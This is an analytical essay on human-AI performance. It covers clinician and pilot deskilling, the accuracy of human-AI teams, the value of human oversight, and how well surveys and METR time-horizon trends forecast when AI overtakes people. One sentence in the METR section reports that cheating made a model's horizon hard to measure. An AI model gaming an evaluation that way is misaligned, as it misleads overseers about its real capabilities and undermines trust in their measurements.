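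The average number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, or about 20%, which is nearly the same proportion as the fall in the main measure. Critics also object that this drop wasn't statistically significant, as Margondai and colleagues report, but that is weak evidence against a real decline because the average is a noisier measure. The number of advanced adenomas, which matter most, stayed the same, although there were too few of them to rule out a sizeable change.

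A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using similar software, and counted the patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
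|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The margin of error rules out a lasting fall among the experienced doctors as large, in relative terms, as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors did better with the software, but their later results, adjusted for differences between patients, were about the same as at the start. They don't seem to have learned much from it either.

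Both studies can be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, and may have paid less attention when it was off. Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors after removing the software completely, and suggest that any loss may disappear with time. The software also didn't help the experienced doctors in their study, who perhaps never depended on it.

### Pilots and the autopilot

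Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer. In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 of them fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' skills in scanning the instruments and flying by hand were mostly intact, even if they rarely practised them. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed. According to Margondai and colleagues' summary, their minds also wandered more when the automation was flying.

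In the study, pilots kept the physical skills that the autopilot had taken over, but were weaker at the thinking they would need if it failed. Rosenbluth, in *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, reports that pilots get special practice for this reason. Robert Wachter, a professor of medicine quoted in the same article, asks whether losing a skill always matters, since doctors have happily given up many old ones. That depends on whether people will still need the skill, perhaps to correct the machine's decisions.

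### Does a person still add accuracy?

In the customs example, where the system errs on 1% of declarations and an inspector on 3%, the two disagree on 394 of 10,000. If the inspector overrules the system in a random half of these, she corrects about 48 errors and adds about 148, which doubles the total from 100 to about 200. She improves the result only if she is right more than half the times she overrules the system. Since she is right in only a quarter of the disagreements, she has to be good at choosing which ones to act on.

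*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary) better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

The result depended heavily on who was ahead. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 worse than the AI's. One set of experiments shows both patterns with the same design and an equally accurate AI:

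| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own answers. If so, a person working with a machine may improve accuracy the most shortly before the machine overtakes them, and start to reduce it afterwards.

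This evidence mostly concerns older, simpler AI, and the results varied enormously between experiments. In over 95% of the systems, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. A hospital or company might do much better with an arrangement that was rarely tested, such as having an AI reviewer find possible errors in papers and people confirm them. Combinations of people and AI did better at creating things, such as text or pictures, than at choosing between options, although their apparent lead in creative work over whichever partner was better alone could be due to chance.

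In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) updated their analysis for generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images. Across 420 papers, they again found that people did better with AI than without it, by 0.53 standard deviations, but that the two together did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage. Results were better when people and AI divided the work, but other differences between the experiments may explain that.

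*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) tested more recent models in a forecasting tournament on new businesses. Language models, 346 managers and three trained investors predicted which of 30 American technology projects would raise the most money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. They compared the projects in pairs or ranked them while fundraising was still under way. The researchers correlated each ranking with the final totals, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74 and the best investor 0.45. Combining those two rankings gave 0.67, which was worse than the model alone.

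An equal mixture is a crude way to combine a strong forecaster with a weak one, but giving the investor less weight probably wouldn't have beaten the model by much. By the usual formula for averaging two predictors, the mixture's score of 0.67 implies a correlation of about 0.58 between the two rankings. In that case, even the ideal weights would give roughly 0.74, the same as the model alone, because the investor knew hardly anything useful that the model had missed.

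The researchers merged the forecasts afterwards, so the tournament doesn't show what would have happened if the investor and the model had discussed the projects. Thirty projects is also a small sample, and the best of about 20 models will have had some luck. Someone with money for only five projects would have done better to follow the managers' combined ranking than the best investor's, even though the managers' scored only 0.19. The managers' top five projects raised 85% as much as the actual top five, while the best investor's raised 50%.

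### Human and computer chess teams

Chess players have been trying to work with computers for longer than people in most professions. In 1998 Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match where both could consult a program. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess, but this match ended 3–3. In 2005 an online tournament admitted any mixture of people and computers, and teams that combined them did better than the strongest computers alone. Kasparov described in a 2010 essay how two American amateurs with three computers won, ahead of grandmasters who also had programs.

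The amateurs were much weaker players than their programs, so a person can sometimes help with a task even when a machine is better at it. They seem to have won by deciding which positions to examine and comparing the programs' suggestions. But one tournament isn't enough to tell how much of their success came from this skill rather than luck or extra computers.

The tournament took place a year before Rybka's rating passed the best human rating. By 2020 the top program was rated 676 points above the highest human rating ever, enough to take about 98% of the points against such a player. A person that far behind can correct very few of the program's moves. The end of the teams' advantage is poorly documented, and no controlled series of matches seems to date it. In correspondence chess, where players may use programs and have days for each move, nearly all top-level games are now draws. Both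 sides have a person and a program, so the draws don't compare teams with programs alone, but they suggest that people have little to add.

### Looking for errors in the whole system

All these comparisons test whether a person improves individual decisions. A person can also look for an error that affects many decisions, and can find it without being better than the machine at any one of them.

Suppose a new type of form raises the customs system's error rate from 1% to 10%. Each week the inspector judges 200 declarations without seeing the system's answers. She normally disagrees with it on about eight, mostly because of her own mistakes, but after the change she disagrees on about 25. She can't be sure which of the 25 the system got wrong, but she has good reason to ask for an investigation. Overruling the system at random would have doubled its errors.

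Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist who wrote an editorial on the Polish study, makes a similar case for human oversight. He told Rosenbluth that developers train a model at one point in time, and its performance can get worse as the world changes. The University of Michigan's hospital faced this problem when the pandemic brought a flood of spurious alerts from its sepsis model, and it switched the model off. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled provide little evidence about human oversight of this kind, because they scored performance on set tasks and didn't test whether anyone would notice a gradual decline over months. The Swedish mammography trial didn't test this either, since it compared two ways of organising the reading of images.

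People don't always supervise automated systems well. Michigan's unemployment agency had staff throughout the two years in which its MiDAS system wrongly accused people of fraud. A supervisor has to check a sample of cases, have the authority to stop the system, and still be able to judge a case without its help. The pilots in Casner's study had the most trouble with the skills a supervisor needs, such as recognising a failure. Regular work without the machine may keep those skills in use, and it also shows whether they are declining. The Polish clinics could measure their doctors' unaided performance only because the software was off on some days.

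## Can the next crossing be predicted?

A hospital deciding which skills its doctors should keep practising would want to know when software will outperform doctors at each one. In 2016, a large group of AI researchers estimated when AI would overtake people at many tasks. Some of those dates have passed, so those forecasts can now be checked.

### Forecasts from 2016

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers in May and June 2016 for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They asked when each of 32 milestones would become feasible, and at least 24 people answered about each. Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and took the year when the average reached 50% as the median forecast.

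| Milestone | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | Start of 2020 | July 2019: a program called Pluribus beat professionals at six-player no-limit poker |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop worker | Start of 2022 | Late: robots fold reasonably reliably in 2026, but none has publicly matched a shop worker's speed |
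| Write Python code for simple algorithms such as sorting | Mid-2024 | August 2021: OpenAI's Codex |
| Assemble any Lego set from its instructions | Late 2024 | Late: no public demonstration by 2026 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | Start of 2026 | March 2023: GPT-4 got the top grade in an American history exam that includes essays |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, an American undergraduate mathematics contest | 2050 | November 2025: DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on a paper where the best entrant scored 90 |

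Some of these dates are debatable. Pluribus never entered the World Series, and DeepSeek's model was tested on the previous year's Putnam exam, so its training data might have included the solutions. But choosing different events would move most of the dates by months, while the Putnam forecast was wrong by about 24 years.

The researchers expected the two tasks that need hands too early, and the four that need only text or symbols too late. Six cases can't establish a pattern, though, and the choice of cases matters because a forecast for 2050 can so far only have come true early or still be open. A fairer check would score all 32 milestones against the probability that the researchers gave each one of arriving by now. They expected 20 of the 32 within ten years. Even if the forecasts were perfect, about half of all milestones would arrive before their median dates, so four early arrivals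 and two late ones don't by themselves show bias.

Some milestones can't be scored. The researchers expected a program to win at least half its games against the best StarCraft players by 2022. AlphaStar outperformed nearly all players, but DeepMind never showed that it could win half its games against the very best.

Researchers' forecasts for mathematics have remained far off. In 2016 they expected AI to prove theorems fit for top journals by about 2059. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey that moved the forecast to about 2045. The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI published in October 2026 suggest that the real date will be much earlier, if it hasn't passed already, although mathematicians haven't yet refereed most of them.

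### The same question in different words

Researchers in these surveys also predicted when machines would do every task, or every occupation, better and more cheaply than people. In 2023, 1,714 researchers answered about tasks and 774 about occupations. In each round, the predicted dates for tasks and occupations differ by more than half a century.

| Year of the answers | Researchers | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations |
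|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The size of the 2022 sample comes from the journal version of the 2023 survey. The last row comes from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives that date and reports that the researchers answered in December 2024, so the newest published forecasts were already well over a year old. Only 10% of the people invited replied. The survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences it recruits from.

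A machine that does every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job, so the last column should be no later than the one before it. Grace and colleagues don't know why it is later. Before the question on all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers one at a time, which may have made full automation seem harder. Some may also have estimated when companies *would* replace workers, although the question asked when they *could*.

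A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. Some respondents gave the probability that machines would do all tasks within 10, 20 and 50 years, while others gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. Anyone with a settled view would give consistent answers to both versions, but in 2023 the first wording put the 50% point 34 years away and the second put it 17 years away. The survey gives the two versions equal weight because nobody knows which is more accurate, so the 2047 date in the table depends partly on that choice.

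The forecast date for all tasks moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023. Wording can't explain the shift, because almost all the questions stayed the same, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Over the same period, the forecasts for 32 specific tasks moved only one year closer on average, and 11 of them moved further away, so respondents evidently don't work out the date for all tasks by adding up their views on particular ones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns of another bias: people who are optimistic about AI's potential may be more likely to become AI researchers.

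I'd trust the surveys to show that expectations have moved closer, and not to say which year a crossing will come.

### Extending a trend

Extrapolation extends a line through past results instead of relying on people's opinions. It assumes that whatever drove the progress will continue, which covers many factors. When Grace and colleagues asked what had driven AI progress over the previous decade, researchers credited cheaper computing, funding, data, better algorithms and their own effort. They thought that halving any one of these would have slowed progress substantially.

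METR's time horizons are the best-known series to extrapolate. METR tests AI agents mostly on software tasks, and fits a curve of success against task length to find the length that an agent completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, the horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025. (A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.)

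The doubling time depends on where the line starts. The last column below shows when each line, extended from Opus 4.5, would reach a horizon of 167 hours, about a month of full-time work.

| Start of the fitted period | Doubling time | One-month horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 131 days | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 89 days | February 2027 |

All three lines use METR's own data, yet their predictions differ by 17 months over a fairly short forecast. Starting the line late makes sense if progress really sped up in 2024, but it leaves fewer models to fit, so each model's luck affects the line more. The next results fit the fastest line best. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, roughly a month earlier than that line predicted.

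METR can't follow the trend much further with its current tasks. It estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more, but considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. Cheating, which made GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon hard to measure, adds to the uncertainty.

A horizon also has to correspond to something people care about. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) try to predict when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They previously based their forecast on METR's horizons, but they write that nobody knows which horizon would be enough, or whether any finite one would be. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the gain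 is 0.5, and doubling the gain to 1 makes them twice as fast. This measure is closer to what a company wants to know, but harder to obtain.

### Experts and the trend

In April 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel to forecast METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate, which was then 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5. The median forecast for when it would reach eight hours was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public.

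The experts' two answers are hard to reconcile. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in just over eight months means doubling about every seven months, and at that pace the horizon would pass eight hours around September 2027. It would take until 2030 only if progress slowed sharply from the start of 2027. Some experts may expect such a slowdown, or they may find the results of steady doubling hard to believe. In another 2026 report, the institute wrote that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

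Better benchmark forecasts might not settle the larger disagreements, because people can agree about next year's scores and still disagree by decades about what those scores will lead to. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later. The two groups predicted the year's results about equally well. Those who expected it later did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

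### Which curve?

A benchmark score can't double forever, so forecasters often fit a curve that levels off. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) fitted a straight line and two S-shaped curves to the best score to date on five benchmarks. The logistic curve is symmetrical and rises fastest halfway to its ceiling. The Gompertz curve is lopsided, rising fastest at 37% of its ceiling and then taking longer to level off. Krakauer compared the fits using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises extra adjustable numbers. Lower values are better, but a difference of less than about 2 means little.

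| Benchmark | Data points | Logistic | Gompertz | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 7 | 25.9 | 26.1 | 27.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 10 | 44.3 | 45.0 | 43.5 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 36.0 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 10 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 37.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 8 | 16.7 | 16.8 | 29.6 |

The two S-curves are never more than 1.3 apart, which is too close to choose between them on any of the five benchmarks. The straight line is clearly better on MATH and clearly worse on GPQA Diamond.

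Suppose a system scores 20% on a benchmark now and 40% a year from now. All three shapes can pass through both points, with the S-curves levelling off at 100%.

| Curve | Score after 6 months | Reaches 65% | Reaches 90% | Reaches 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 30.0% | 2.3 years | 3.5 years | 3.9 years |
| Logistic | 29.0% | 2.0 years | 3.7 years | 5.4 years |
| Gompertz | 29.7% | 2.3 years | 4.8 years | 7.8 years |

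On a 500-question test, chance moves a score of 30% by about two points either way, so the six-month result couldn't show which curve is right. The choice of curve hardly matters if the human baseline is 65%, because all three curves cross it within about four months of each other, but with a baseline of 98% the predicted dates are almost four years apart.

The ceiling is even harder to estimate from early scores. Two logistic curves that start at 0.25%, one with a ceiling of 100% and the other with a ceiling of 50%, can be at 4.7% and 4.5% after three years, then at 88% and 47% after eight. Only the first would ever pass a baseline of 65%. Krakauer's fits used much later data and still got some ceilings wrong. The best curve for HumanEval levels off at 104%, which is impossible, and the one for GPQA Diamond levels off at 92%, a score that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had already beaten in February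 2026.

### How much later does reliability come?

Few employers would hand over work to a system that fails half the time. Toby Ord's constant-hazard model estimates how long a task can be if the system has to succeed more often. It assumes that an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. If *T* is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is then

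2^(−t/T)

which is the formula for a software fault's survival, written with halvings. Setting it to 0.8 gives *t* = 0.32*T*, and setting it to 0.99 gives *t* = 0.0145*T*. (The first figure is closer to a third than to the quarter that Margondai and colleagues report.) An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would have an 80% horizon of a little over three hours and a 99% horizon of about nine minutes.

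The model can be used to estimate how much later an agent would reach a higher success rate. The length of task that an agent completes 99% of the time must double 6.1 times to grow from 0.0145*T* to *T*. If horizons double every 89 days, an agent would succeed at 99% of tasks of a given length about 18 months after it succeeded at half of them. If horizons double every 196 days, the delay would be more than three years.

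Claude Opus 4.5 doesn't fit the model well. METR first estimated its 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, on an older set of tasks. From that, the model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes (32% of the 50% horizon), but METR measured 27 minutes (9%). GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a shorter 50% horizon than Opus 4.5, at 2 hours 42 minutes, but a longer 80% horizon, at 32 minutes, so which system ranks higher depends on the required success rate. Opus 4.5's mismatch with the model may be smaller than it looks, because the 95% interval for its 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. If the true value were at the bottom of that range, 27 minutes would be 25% of it.

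One possible explanation is that the agent can't do some tasks, however short they are. If it always failed 16% of tasks at every length and had a constant hazard on the rest, its 80% horizon would be 9% of its 50% horizon, which matches METR's measurement. It would then have no 99% horizon, because it would fail at least 16% of even the shortest tasks. A logistic curve like METR's can pass through the same two measurements, but it gives a 99% horizon of about seven seconds. Ord's model gives about four minutes. A forecaster who knows only the 50% and 80% horizons therefore can't predict when the agent will be reliable enough to work unsupervised. To predict that, the forecaster would need results from many trials on short, easy tasks, where failures are rare.

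### From passing a test to doing the work

Forecasts of driverless cars in the 2010s show that a crossing in use can come later than a good test result suggests. In November 2007, six driverless cars finished a 60-mile course through mock city traffic in a race run by the American military's research agency. In 2012, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. Ford announced in 2016 that it would have cars without steering wheels in a commercial ride service by 2021. In 2019, Elon Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year.

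Waymo opened driverless rides to the general public in October 2020, in part of the Phoenix area. Ford closed its self-driving venture in 2022. Tesla began a small robotaxi service in 2025, with an employee in each car. The first good statistical evidence that Waymo's cars had fewer injury crashes than human drivers covered driving up to October 2023, nearly 16 years after the race.

The forecasters were right that cars could drive themselves. Finishing a course shows that a car can drive safely, but a public service also needs failures to be rare. Companies had to find and correct failures that might occur once in 100,000 miles, map each city, get permits and drive enough miles to measure how often the cars still failed. A forecast of when a car will first complete a route doesn't account for this work.

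The definition of a self-driving car also made a difference of many years. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), a survey of experts, asked about "level four" cars by the end of 2019 and "level five" cars by the end of 2021. A level-four car drives itself within a limited area or set of conditions, and a level-five car can go anywhere a person could drive. In late 2019 Waymo was giving a few passengers near Phoenix rides with nobody at the wheel, so the level-four prediction arguably came true. Nobody has yet built a level-five car.

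Something similar may be happening with AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that the best systems complete research tasks that take experts hours to days, and that some staff at leading AI companies delegate all their coding. It also notes that GPT-6 fails some OpenAI debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete, and that success on benchmarks doesn't always make people more productive.

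### A forecast for trucking

The researchers surveyed in 2016 expected machines to drive trucks better and more cheaply than people by 2027. In spring 2025 the American company Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody driving, then put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck maker's request. The following observations would be more useful than another survey for forecasting when driverless trucks will overtake human truckers.

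| Observation | Why a forecaster needs it |
|---|---|
| Miles with nobody in the cab, by type of road, weather and time of day | Shows how much evidence exists, and for which conditions |
| Crashes by severity, and the rate for human truckers on the same routes | Supplies the human baseline that the trucks have to pass |
| Crashes and near misses for each software release on unchanged routes | Shows whether there is an improvement to extrapolate |
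| Requests for remote help, and breakdowns that need a person at the roadside | Shows how much of the driver's job people still do |
| Failures that recur after a repair | Shows whether the correction loop works |
| Full cost per mile, including remote staff and rescues | "More cheaply" was half of the 2016 question |

Companies already have most of this information but publish little of it. If near misses rise and fall with crashes, they are especially useful, because they are much more common and so a trend shows up sooner.

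The size of the fleet limits how soon anyone could confirm a crossing. Suppose human truckers have a serious crash once every 5 million miles. By the rule for crash-free driving, driverless trucks would need to cover 15 million miles without a serious crash to show that they do better. A hundred trucks that each drive 150,000 miles a year would reach that total in one year, but ten would take a decade.
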